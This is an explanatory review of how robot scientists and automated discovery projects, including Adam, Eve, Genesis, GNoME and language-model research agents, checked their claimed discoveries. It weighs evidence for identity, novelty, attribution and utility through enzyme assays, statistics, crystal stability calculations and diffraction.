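# How robot-scientist and automated discovery projects validated their own outputs

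## What an automated discovery claims, and what could show it true

Automated discovery is the use of software, often with laboratory robots, to do parts of research that scientists have traditionally done themselves. In the 1960s the program DENDRAL worked out the structures of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe DENDRAL as the first application of artificial intelligence to a problem of scientific reasoning. Later programs derived algebraic laws from tables of data. Hardly any of these programs could run an experiment, so people supplied the measurements and ran any tests needed to check the answers.

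Robots have since closed part of that gap. Suppose a laboratory wants a new blue pigment. Software proposes a compound of three metals and oxygen that ought to be blue. Robots weigh, mix and bake the powders. An instrument measures the product, and a program interprets the measurement. The result might be that the pigment is too green, that the wrong compound formed or that nothing reacted, and it shapes the next proposal. Projects differ a great deal in how much of this loop they automate.

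### Which steps the machines do

Sparkes and colleagues define a robot scientist as a system that generates hypotheses from a computer model of its field, designs experiments to test them, runs those experiments on robots, interprets the data and repeats the cycle. Their yeast-genetics robot, Adam, was meant to run without people except for restocking. But people had built its model, and so had set the limits of what it could propose.

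A self-driving laboratory is closely related to a robot scientist. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, define it as a system that uses automation and AI to operate and select each successive experiment without human intervention. They distinguish it from high-throughput experimentation, in which experts design the experiments or fix the list before the campaign starts. A person normally still picks the target. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the biomedical versions, describes these laboratories as choosing experiments "toward a user-defined goal". A robot scientist tests a statement about the world, such as that a particular gene makes a particular enzyme, while a self-driving laboratory more often searches for a better recipe, though many systems fit both descriptions. "Without human intervention" is also not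 always literally true. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Patrick Sisson describes the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, stopping at night because of a jammed rack or a spilled sample, and a graduate student logging in from bed to try to fix it.

Other projects automate only the proposing of hypotheses and leave the testing to others. Crystal-predicting models generate arrangements of atoms that should hold together as solids, sometimes millions of them. Protein structure predictors such as AlphaFold take a protein's amino acid sequence and predict the three-dimensional shape it should fold into. In *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) rightly classify both as hypothesis generation, since even when a prediction is excellent, nobody has yet made the crystal or measured the fold.

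Research agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, cover different stages of research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any such system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The stages include finding ideas, reading literature, writing and running code, analysing results, drafting the manuscript and, for some systems, reviewing manuscripts. Most of the experiments are computations, but Sisson reports that an OpenAI agent connected to robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks worked through more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent compared with a published benchmark.

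Ding and colleagues argue that capability carried over from the early robot scientists to language-model agents, but verification did not. The early systems logged each hypothesis in machine-readable form, so an outsider could trace a claim back to its origin. Language-model agents have powerful tools for searching, planning and criticising their own work, but self-criticism is no substitute for an independent check.

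Musslick and colleagues credit Adam as the first fully automated machine to discover novel scientific knowledge. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) found no verified case as of July 2026 of an agent making a genuinely novel discovery and validating it experimentally, by itself, from end to end. Both statements can be true because the second requires the agent to do all the validation itself, and people did some of the confirming for Adam.

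### Four claims in one

A discovery claim, meaning a statement that a system found something, consists of four claims. *Identity* is the claim that the thing is what the report describes. *Novelty* is the claim that nobody had found it before. *Attribution* is the claim that the finding came from the system, not from chance or from answers already in its training data. *Utility* is the claim that the thing is useful.

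In the pigment example, the laboratory announces that its software predicted a new compound, its robots made it, and it is a fine blue. Careful measurement shows that the powder is that compound. Then a ceramics chemist points to a 1974 article that reports the same compound, in a journal that the laboratory's database does not index. The laboratory identified the compound correctly but was wrong to call it new.

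If there were no 1974 article, but the robots had baked 500 of the 600 possible mixtures, the compound would be real and new. The software would still deserve almost no credit, because picking mixtures at random would very probably have turned up the same compound. Even if the software did deserve the credit, the claim of utility would fail if the colour faded after a week in the sun. And if the powder sold very well as paint but was a mixture of two known oxides rather than the reported compound, the claim of utility would hold and the claim of identity would fail.

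The four claims are not fully independent. Novelty depends on identity, because a compound's absence from every database doesn't show that the powder in the crucible is new if the powder is something else. But each claim needs different evidence. Instruments provide evidence of identity, and literature searches provide evidence of novelty. Attribution requires a comparison with simpler methods, and utility requires someone to use the discovery.

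Others have divided these claims in similar ways. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, ask that a predicted material be credible, novel and useful, where credible means that a chemist could make it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) treats novelty, importance and validity as separate judgments, and adds that a claim can be new to a model but already known in the literature. Neither list includes attribution, which becomes hard to leave out once a company announces that its machine made the discovery.

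In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI agents in its biology laboratory had discovered an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The fullest account of the dispute over this claim, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), is a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to that summary, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic said that nobody had catalogued the pattern before.

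Some critics replied that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found this pattern. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's model, and Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did. These objections are about what counts as a discovery, whether the finding was new, and who deserves credit for it. None is about whether the repeats exist, so proving that they do would not resolve the dispute.

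### Ground truth, and what stands in for it

The straightforward way to check an answer is to compare it with ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the system under test. Ground truth is plentiful for a program that reads handwritten digits, because people can read the digits too. There is none for a new scientific discovery, because a result only counts as a discovery if nobody already knew it. An evaluator can instead test the system on old problems with settled answers, though the system may have already seen them, or run an experiment and wait for the result.

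The wait varies greatly by field. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often immediately. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, since a compound that kills tumour cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues distinguish verification, which is checking whether a workflow was built and executed correctly, from validation, which is checking whether its result corresponds to physical reality. In the physical sciences, only measurement can validate a result. They think this explains why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation. That seems right, but although a machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, it doesn't show whether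 anyone had proved it before or whether the system found the argument or recalled it.

Where ground truth is missing, projects usually rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to compute or measure and stands in for the one that matters. Adam's plate readers, for example, measured how much light passed through each yeast culture as a proxy for how well the cells had grown. Proxies are unavoidable and mostly harmless, but they cause problems when a system searches thousands of candidates for the best proxy value, because the search will also find candidates that score well on the proxy but not on the quantity that matters.

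The usual remedy is an orthogonal check, a second test that relies on a different physical or logical principle from the first. If each test wrongly passes one bad result in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one bad result in a hundred will pass both. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at one in ten, and repeating the test doesn't lower it. Real pairs of tests fall somewhere between. *Discovery Foundation Models* says that independence among people and programs also comes in degrees, and that the case to avoid is a single system proposing the hypothesis, choosing the experiment, interpreting the result and grading its own conclusion.

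### Four ideas from crystal chemistry

Several of the best-documented disputes concern crystals, and they turn on a few technical ideas.

**Density functional theory (DFT)** is a method for calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms from quantum mechanics. An exact calculation has to follow every electron in relation to every other, which is impractical for most solids, so DFT works with the overall density of electrons instead. The result is approximate because nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy. Cheetham and Seshadri stress that DFT calculations also commonly cover only a small repeating block of atoms at what is effectively absolute zero, and so leave out many of the effects of heat.

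**The convex hull** turns those energies into a prediction of stability. For two elements, A and B, a graph shows the energy per atom of every known compound of the two against its composition, with the pure elements at zero. The hull is the line a string would form if stretched tight underneath the points. A compound on the hull cannot lower its energy by splitting into others. Suppose the compound AB lies at −1.0 electronvolts per atom and a proposed compound, A₃B, lies at −0.45. A₃B is halfway in composition between pure A and AB, where the hull is at −0.5. The candidate is therefore 0.05 above the hull and is predicted to tend to decompose into A and AB. This prediction depends on knowing the competing compounds, since A₃B would have looked stable if AB were unknown.

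Powder X-ray diffraction (XRD) is the standard way to identify what a synthesis has produced. X-rays bounce off the layers of atoms in a crystal and reinforce one another only at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. The angle θ of a peak gives the spacing d between layers through Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where. Because a powder contains grains pointing in every direction, its pattern reduces a three-dimensional structure to a single line of peaks, which loses information. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, warn that many theoretical structures may give identical patterns, so even an excellent match does not guarantee the right structure. They want chemists to consider whether known compounds could explain the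 same peaks before announcing anything new.

**Order and disorder** cause the most trouble. In table salt, sodium and chlorine alternate in a regular grid. Potassium chloride has the same grid, slightly larger. The two can form a single disordered crystal, Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, in which each metal position holds sodium or potassium at random and x can take any value from 0 to 1. An ordered crystal with the same ingredients would have every sodium and every potassium in its own assigned place, say in alternating layers, and would count as a different compound.

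XRD can often tell such cases apart. Two salts ground together show two sets of peaks. The random mixture shows one set, in between, and an ordered version would usually add extra peaks. A measurement of chemical composition cannot separate the three, because it averages over the sample and gives half sodium and half potassium each time. XRD has trouble distinguishing elements with similar numbers of electrons, because X-rays scatter from electrons. Sodium and potassium ions differ enough, with 10 and 18 electrons. But tin and antimony are next to each other in the periodic table, so an ordered arrangement of the two can be nearly invisible to XRD.

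DFT errs here in a predictable direction, towards order. Whether a crystal is ordered or disordered at temperature T depends on the free energy, E − TS, where S is the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are available. For a random half-and-half mixture, the entropy is k ln 2 per metal position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 900 kelvin, a modest furnace temperature, this favours the random crystal by about 0.05 electronvolts per metal atom. At absolute zero the entropy term vanishes. Cheetham and Seshadri explain that a calculation at absolute zero, on a small block in which each atom must have a definite place, will therefore return an ordered crystal even where any real furnace would produce a disordered one. The ordered crystal looks like a discovery because it is missing from the databases, but someone who bakes the ingredients may well get the disordered mixture that chemists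 have known for decades.

The sections below follow the process from prediction to correction. They start with robot scientists whose builders repeated results by a different method, then cover calculated crystals and the powders that robots made, searches for earlier discoverers, and tests of whether an algorithm deserved the credit. Later sections cover protein predictors, language-model agents, and how much checking is enough when most outputs will never be tested.

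## Repeating the robot's result by a different method: Adam and Eve

Ross King's group, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, built the yeast robot Adam and then a second robot, Eve. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Eve the forerunner of the self-driving laboratory. Both robots measured how yeast grew, and their software used those measurements to draw conclusions about molecules it could not observe. The group then checked some of those conclusions by methods that do not involve growth. The checks were good, but they covered less of the robots' output than later summaries suggest.

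### From a missing gene to a growth curve

Yeast relies on enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. For some reactions, biologists knew that yeast must have an enzyme but not which gene encodes it. They call such an enzyme an orphan. In their 2009 study, King's group used Adam to look for the genes that encode these orphan enzymes.

Adam started from a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules, that let a program trace routes from nutrients to what the cell needs. The study's *Supporting Online Material* describes how the software formed its hypotheses. It listed the reactions that had no gene assigned and kept those whose loss would cut a route and disturb growth. For each one, it looked up genes that encode the same class of enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Genes with similar sequences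 often share an ancestor and a function, so each match became a hypothesis about which yeast gene encodes the enzyme. For 2-aminoadipate transaminase, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, the database held a single gene, from the brown rat. Three yeast genes, YER152C, BNA3 and ARO8, resembled it.

To test a hypothesis, Adam took a strain lacking the suspected gene from its freezer and grew it alongside the ordinary strain. Each strain grew with and without an added nutrient that is within two reactions of the orphan enzyme in the model. If the gene encodes the enzyme, the nutrient should affect the two strains differently. The four combinations of strain and growth medium, each repeated 24 times, filled a 96-well plate. A balanced layout kept conditions in one part of the plate from favouring one combination. Plate readers tracked the cloudiness of each culture.

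The differences were usually small because biologists had already found the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, as King explains in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*. So the software trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to tell one strain's response from the other's. A classifier can do well by luck, so the software used a randomisation test to measure how often this happened. It shuffled the labels on the replicates, classified them again and repeated this many times. The P value is the estimated probability that a classifier does at least as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones. For YER152C the classifier was right 74 percent of the time and P was 0.0332.

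Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes in this way. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence behind them passed at P below 0.05.

### What the group checked by hand

All of this evidence is indirect, because removing a gene can change how a cell responds to a nutrient even if the gene does not encode the enzyme in question. The group therefore purified the proteins encoded by the three aminoadipate genes and tested them in solution. The reaction moves an amino group from aminoadipate to another molecule, which becomes glutamate. A second, commercially available enzyme then consumes the glutamate and produces a compound that absorbs ultraviolet light, so rising absorbance means that the protein works. The controls were a sample with no protein and a sample with a different yeast protein. All three candidates catalysed the reaction.

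This check was fully independent of Adam's method. It used no living cells and no metabolic model, and a mistake in Adam's classifier could not have affected it. But it covered only one of the 13 enzymes, and one of that enzyme's three genes, ARO8, already had published evidence behind it. Sparkes and colleagues can be read as saying that manual experiments verified three of the 12 new findings, but the experiments verified only two, BNA3 and YER152C. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22 percent, and the group did not choose the enzyme at random.

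The two confirmations also differ in strength. The group built yeast strains lacking two of the genes at once. Losing ARO8 and BNA3 together killed the yeast, while losing ARO8 and YER152C together changed the response to nutrients more than either loss alone. Losing BNA3 and YER152C had much the same effect as losing BNA3 alone, which gives YER152C little support. *Supporting Online Material* therefore concludes that YER152C "probably" encodes the enzyme. The account in Scientific American, two years after the original study, omits the word "probably".

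An enzyme that is active in a test tube may also matter little in a living cell. BNA3 is an example, though for a different reaction, the conversion of kynurenine to kynurenic acid. Earlier work had credited the BNA3 protein with this reaction, and *Supporting Online Material* counts that in Adam's favour because some enzymes can catalyse both this reaction and the aminoadipate reaction. Ohashi, Chaleckis and colleagues (2017), in *Kynurenine aminotransferase activity of Aro8/Aro9 engage tryptophan degradation by producing kynurenic acid*, deleted the candidate genes and measured kynurenic acid inside the cells. Of the single deletions, only that of ARO9 lowered the level. Deleting both ARO8 and ARO9 reduced it to 4 percent of normal, and in preliminary data, also deleting YER152C and BNA3 made no difference. Ohashi and colleagues did not test the aminoadipate reaction, so Adam's result stands,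 but their work weakens one of the arguments supporting it.

YER152C had no known function in 2009. By September 2024, *2-aminoadipate transaminase*, a record in the US government's NCBI gene database, gave it the name of Adam's enzyme as its official name. This does not necessarily mean that another group has replicated the result, since database curators work from published experiments and the experiment here may well be the group's own. Not all specialists have followed the database. *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, a 2023 review, still describes the enzyme as poorly known and counts two versions of it in yeast, not three.

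King wrote in Scientific American that nobody had noted any mistakes in Adam's results, but that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce them. The lack of reported mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the results are correct. King now holds such systems to a stricter standard. He says other laboratories should reproduce a result independently, and that repeating it on the same platform is not enough.

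### A positive control that nobody planned

Before looking for new genes, the group ran a positive control to check whether Adam could find a known answer. Adam repeated a task from an earlier, partly automated robot scientist, working out the functions of deleted genes in a pathway that biologists already understood. It did slightly better than its predecessor.

A second positive control came about by accident. When the group searched the literature on all 20 genes, it found strong evidence that six of the hypotheses were already established. Adam's software had treated them as open because its database was incomplete. The six were therefore not novel, but they were useful for validation because the software had no access to the answers. Five passed Adam's growth test. The sixth, about the gene MEU1, did not (P = 0.1421), and *Supporting Online Material* calls this arguably an error of omission.

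The search also turned up a probable error in the other direction. Adam's software had proposed that the gene BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The growth evidence was strong, as all 11 nutrients that the model predicted would matter did matter, with P below 0.0001. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 encodes part of a switch that controls other enzymes, and losing that switch could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so its software could not generate that explanation. BCY1 might conceivably have both functions. Repeating the growth experiment would not help to decide between the explanations, because both predict the same result.

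| Hypotheses | Number | P below 0.05 | P below 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Already established | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Probably wrong (BCY1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 18 | 13 |

Five out of six is a small sample, and it measures only how often the test accepts a true hypothesis, not how often it accepts a false one. The test accepted 18 of the 20 hypotheses, including the one that is probably false. Nearly all the hypotheses may have been right, since the software had picked them for their resemblance to known genes, or the test may have been easy to pass. To distinguish between these explanations, the group would have needed to put negative controls through the same procedure, such as genes with no plausible connection to the enzyme. The 20 hypotheses included none that the group knew in advance to be false.

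### Twenty tests and one threshold

At a threshold of 0.05, a gene whose loss makes no difference passes by chance one time in twenty. If none of the 20 genes had made a difference, the expected number of passes would have been 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the chance of at least one pass would have been 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Adam got 18 passes, so chance might explain one or two of them but cannot explain most.

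The Bonferroni correction, the usual strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positives in the whole set at or below 5 percent. Eight of the 12 new findings pass, including, by a wide margin, BCY1, the probable mistake. The four that fail include BNA3 (p = 0.0084) and YER152C (p = 0.0332), the only two new genes that the group confirmed by hand.

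The correction is working as intended. A P value measures how clearly two sets of growth curves differ, which depends on how much deleting the gene affects growth. If two other genes can do the same job, the effect is small. Fourteen of Adam's 20 genes have near-duplicates elsewhere in the yeast genome, which is probably also why decades of ordinary genetics had overlooked their functions. So a true hypothesis about a gene with a backup will tend to have a weak P value, while a false one about an important control gene can have a very strong one. Statistical corrections account for chance, but they can't show whether the model's explanation of a real difference in growth is correct. The enzyme assay is better evidence of that than any number of extra plates.

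The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, instead of trying to exclude every one. It ranks the P values and compares the *k*th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/20. The 18th is 0.0332, which is below 0.045, so all 18 remain significant. This procedure seems better for choosing leads to test in the lab, and Bonferroni for entries going straight into a database. Adam also tried up to 11 nutrients per gene, and the published accuracy is that of the best one. The randomisation test allows for this only if the best nutrient was also selected for each shuffle.

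### Lady Lovelace's objection

King's group raised the objection to its own claim that Adam's findings were not new, because they were implicit in the way people had set up the problem. The objection draws on Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The group conceded that the knowledge was modest but denied that it was trivial, since the aminoadipate genes bear on a puzzle some 50 years old. In Scientific American, King adds Alan Turing's reply that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

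Lovelace's objection has some force against Adam's hypotheses, because people chose the similarity search and supplied its data. It has much less force against the results, because nothing in the program determined whether yeast without YER152C would respond differently to a nutrient. Somebody or something had to grow the yeast to find out. The objection casts doubt on attribution but does not affect identity or novelty.

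### Eve and the second target of triclosan

The best-documented finding from Eve, which screens drugs, concerns malaria and triclosan, an antibacterial once common in toothpaste. In *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action*, Bilsland, van Vliet and colleagues (2018) used yeast strains in which they had replaced an essential enzyme, DHFR, with the version from a malaria parasite or from humans. Strains with different versions grew together in one well, each glowing in a different colour. A general poison slows all the strains, whereas a drug that blocks only the parasite's enzyme slows only the strains that depend on it. Every well therefore has a built-in control, which Adam's test lacked.

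Eve screened about 1,600 approved drugs, flagged triclosan and confirmed the hit over a range of doses. Researchers had known since 2001 that triclosan stops malaria parasites growing in culture, so the new claim was about how it does so. The accepted target was the enzyme enoyl reductase, but other groups had shown that the parasite does not need that enzyme's pathway while in red blood cells.

People then did the rest of the validation. They purified the human enzyme and the one from *Plasmodium vivax*, a widespread malaria parasite, and found that halving the human enzyme's activity took about 22 times as much triclosan. They also put the gene for human DHFR into living *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest species. If triclosan works by blocking the parasite's DHFR, a resistant human copy should protect the parasite, and it did, though only partly. The group attributes the incomplete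 protection to the number of gene copies varying from cell to cell. Finally, a computer simulation of the drug fitting into each enzyme favoured the parasite versions by an amount equivalent to roughly three- to fivefold stronger binding.

Bilsland and colleagues reasonably describe the screen, the enzyme assay, the parasite experiment and the simulation as independent lines of evidence, but these do not all support the same claim. The group could not obtain stable *P. falciparum* enzyme, so the enzyme assay used a different species from the parasite experiment. For the drug-resistant forms of the enzyme, which matter most medically, the only evidence comes from the yeast screen and the simulation. The parasite experiment is still the most persuasive check in either robot's record, because it tested the proposed mechanism in the organism that causes the disease and could easily have failed.

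It is still unclear whether the finding is useful. Results in infected mice had been contradictory, and the group thought chemists might have to modify triclosan. Drug designers also still work on the older target, enoyl reductase. *Structure-Based Design and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening of Combinatorial Library of Triclosan Analogues* (2023) designs variants of triclosan against this enzyme and calls it a well-known validated target. The two ideas are compatible, since triclosan may block one enzyme in the liver stage of the infection and the other in the blood stage.

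### Turning the robot on the literature

Eve later checked results that people had published. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, ran text-mining software over 12,260 papers on breast cancer. It extracted about 35,925 statements that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. The group kept the 74 that were of medical interest and involved drugs it could buy. Two teams, working months apart in the same laboratory with slightly different protocols, used Eve to test these statements in two lines of breast cancer cells.

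They found 43 statements (58 percent) "repeatable" and 22 (30 percent) "reproducible" or "robust". The 22 consist of six results that Eve confirmed in the original cell line, four that it confirmed in the other line, and 12 whose original papers used different cells altogether. One result, that the drug SAHA lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, is counted twice, so the correct total is 21 statements, or 28 percent. It is the only result that both teams confirmed in both cell lines.

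The 58 percent figure is much weaker than it sounds. A statement counted as repeatable if any one of up to four tests reached P below 0.05, even if the change went in the opposite direction to the published one, as it did for about a third of the 43. For instance, resveratrol, a plant compound, was reported to raise the activity of the tumour-suppressing gene PTEN, but Eve found that the compound lowered it in both cell lines. If no drug had affected any gene, about 14 of the 74 statements would still have counted as repeatable with four independent tests each, about seven of them in the published direction.

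Some of the P values also look slightly too small. The one for caffeic acid and the gene p53 is 0.0439453, or 45/1024, which is the probability that exactly eight of ten replicates rise. A sign test, which compares the number of rises with the number of falls, should also include the probabilities of nine and ten rises. That brings the P value to 0.055, just above the significance threshold.

The 30 percent figure is sounder because it counts only results in the right direction. It still doesn't show how much of the cancer literature is true, because the group did not choose the 74 statements at random. Roper and colleagues also point out that a failure may reflect cell lines that have diverged between laboratories, a different protocol or a mistake of their own. They estimate that testing the remaining statements would cost about $278 each.

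In two cases the software extracted a claim about the drug silibinin that human readers could not find in the paper, and Eve found a strong effect anyway. Roper and colleagues present these as serendipitous discoveries, which they may be. But the results also suggest that a fairly high dose of a drug changes the expression of many genes. If so, finding some effect is weak support for any particular claim. The group checked the text mining only for the 43 statements that had already passed, so nobody knows how often a misread statement fails.

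### Genesis and the group's recent results

The group's next robot is much larger. *Genesis* (2024), a progress report, describes 1,000 computer-controlled miniature bioreactors, which are vessels for growing cells. The completed system should run 1,000 hypothesis-led experimental cycles a day. The report covers the hardware and databases but includes no discoveries. If people checked the new robot's results by hand at the rate they checked Adam's, one enzyme per study, they would directly test only a tiny share of them.

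Two publications from 2026 return to yeast. *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, 2026) studies genes without known functions, as Adam did. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) combines logical rules like Adam's with language-model agents that design the experiments. Each hypothesis links a nutrient to resistance against a chemical stress. The automated laboratory tested each one by measuring growth and then using a mass spectrometer to measure how much of the nutrient had built up inside the cells. People still prepared solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety.

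This time the experiments included negative controls. In the first experiment, the amino acid arginine made caffeine more toxic to yeast, as the system had predicted. Alanine, the control, also made it more toxic, but by less. Without the control, arginine's whole effect would have seemed specific to arginine, when part of it was a general effect of adding amino acids. Tests of four of the nine hypotheses found an effect specific to the proposed nutrient, and in three of those four the effect went in the predicted direction.

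Mass spectrometry narrowed this further, with only the arginine result matching the predictions for both growth and build-up. Brunnsåker and colleagues present as a discovery their finding that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. The protection appeared as predicted, but the level of aminoadipate inside the cells changed in the opposite direction to the prediction, so the effect may well be real while the reason for expecting it was wrong.

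## Calculated stability as a stand-in for existence: GNoME and later crystal lists

King's group could follow up a doubtful hypothesis by growing yeast or purifying an enzyme, but projects that predict crystals often stop before anyone makes one. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced the results of GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration). *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. "Stable" meant that density functional theory (DFT) placed the crystal on the convex hull. The dispute that followed was about how well this calculation predicts what a chemist would get by trying to make the crystal.

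### How GNoME checked its own candidates

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that checked candidate crystals first with a neural network and then with DFT. The team trained the network to estimate a crystal's energy, starting with about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds. Other software generated candidates by replacing one element in an existing crystal with a similar one, either everywhere or in only some of its positions. This produced more than a billion candidates, far too many for DFT, so the team estimated their energies with the network and used DFT to recalculate only those that looked close to stable. The team then added the DFT results to the training data and used the stable crystals as starting points for further substitutions. They ran this loop six times.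 A separate branch began with chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising one.

In the first round, DFT confirmed fewer than 6 percent of the structures that the network had passed. By the last round it confirmed more than 80 percent, except in the branch that began with formulas, where it confirmed 33 percent. Merchant and colleagues call this share the hit rate. It measures how well the network predicts DFT's results, which is useful because DFT takes a lot of computing time, but it doesn't measure how many of the crystals chemists could make.

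The second stage depends on the energy above the hull, which is the gap between a compound's energy and the hull at the same composition. In the earlier example, the compound AB had an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom, and the hull at the composition A₃B was at −0.5. Suppose a search finds a lower-energy arrangement of A₃B at −0.55 and a new compound, A₂B, at −0.68. Both lie below the old hull, which is at −0.667 for A₂B, so both look like discoveries. But once A₃B joins the hull, the line from A₃B to AB passes through −0.70 at A₂B, so A₂B is 0.02 above the new hull and no longer counts as stable.

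The same competition explains GNoME's two totals. About 2.2 million structures were stable relative to the older databases, but only 381,000 remained on the hull when they were also compared with one another. The new structures displaced at least 5,000 materials previously listed as stable. Merchant and colleagues expect future discoveries to displace some of GNoME's structures too.

The final network's average error was 0.011 electronvolts per atom, which is tiny compared with the energy of a typical compound but about as large as many of the gaps that separate stable crystals from unstable ones. A network can therefore have an excellent average error and still label many unstable crystals as stable. For this reason, Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for models that predict stability, scores them on whether they sort crystals correctly as well as on average error. But its reference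 answers also come from DFT. A false positive on this benchmark is a crystal that a model predicts to be stable and DFT calculates to be unstable, so the benchmark cannot count crystals that are stable according to DFT but don't form in a furnace.

### What 736 matches can show

Merchant and colleagues recalculated many of the crystals with r²SCAN, which is more accurate than their standard approximation for the part of the energy that nobody knows exactly. Of the compounds with two or three elements, 84 percent remained stable, as did 86.8 percent of the tested compounds with four. This makes it unlikely that most of the list is an artifact of one approximation. But the recalculation was not a very independent check, because it started from the same perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero.

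Experiments provided a more independent check. GNoME's candidates were all derived from copies of databases the team saved in 2021, and chemists elsewhere kept making crystals after that. The team compared its list with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects measured structures, and found 736 matches, so the method can propose crystals that exist.

The 736 matches do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the listed crystals chemists had tried to make. The rate would be 92 percent if they had tried 800 and 10 percent if they had tried 7,360. Dividing 736 by the 381,000 crystals on the list gives 0.2 percent, but that understates the rate because nobody has attempted most of them. The 736 probably come from the easier part of the list, since chemists tend to try compounds that resemble ones they already know how to make, and they seldom publish failures.

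Merchant and colleagues do give a denominator for one comparison. The Materials Project added 3,182 compositions after the team saved its copy of the data, and GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, or 69 percent. The structure also matched in 91 percent of those cases. This comparison measures how much GNoME missed but doesn't show how much of its list is wrong. Since the Materials Project accepts compounds that exist only as calculations, some of the agreement is between one DFT calculation and another.

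### Ten entries at random

Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list as experimental chemists would. They drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in the database of stable structures and searched the ICSD for each one's structure type, meaning its pattern of atomic positions regardless of which elements fill them. They found all ten structure types in the ICSD.

One of the ten was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium (Hf) and zirconium (Zr) are one of the most similar pairs of elements in the periodic table, and niobium (Nb) would probably mix with them as well. Writing M for any of the three gives M₁₆Ir₈N₄, which simplifies to M₄Ir₂N. Chemists reported Zr₄Ir₂N in 1967. The GNoME entry is new only if each of the three metals occupies its own positions in the crystal, and Cheetham and Seshadri think this unlikely.

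Ten out of ten is compatible with a true share as low as 74 percent, so the sample is small but still informative. A compound with a familiar structure type can also be new, and Cheetham and Seshadri themselves count a new composition in a known structure type as a discovery. Their more damaging criticism is that many entries describe one particular arrangement of elements that would actually mix at random, which makes the "new compound" another blend in a family that chemists know well.

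Their symmetry statistics, which cover the whole list, support this. A space group is the full set of symmetries of a crystal. The two most common space groups in the ICSD account for about 16 percent of its structures but only 2.3 percent of GNoME's. GNoME's four most common groups, which account for 35 percent of its structures, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the ICSD's top 24 groups lacks one, and it accounts for about 1 percent of ICSD structures. Artificial ordering would have this effect, just as painting each tile in a row of identical tiles a slightly different shade would stop the row from looking the same from either end. Part of the gap could also come from the large number of GNoME compounds with many elements, which offer more ways to break a symmetry.

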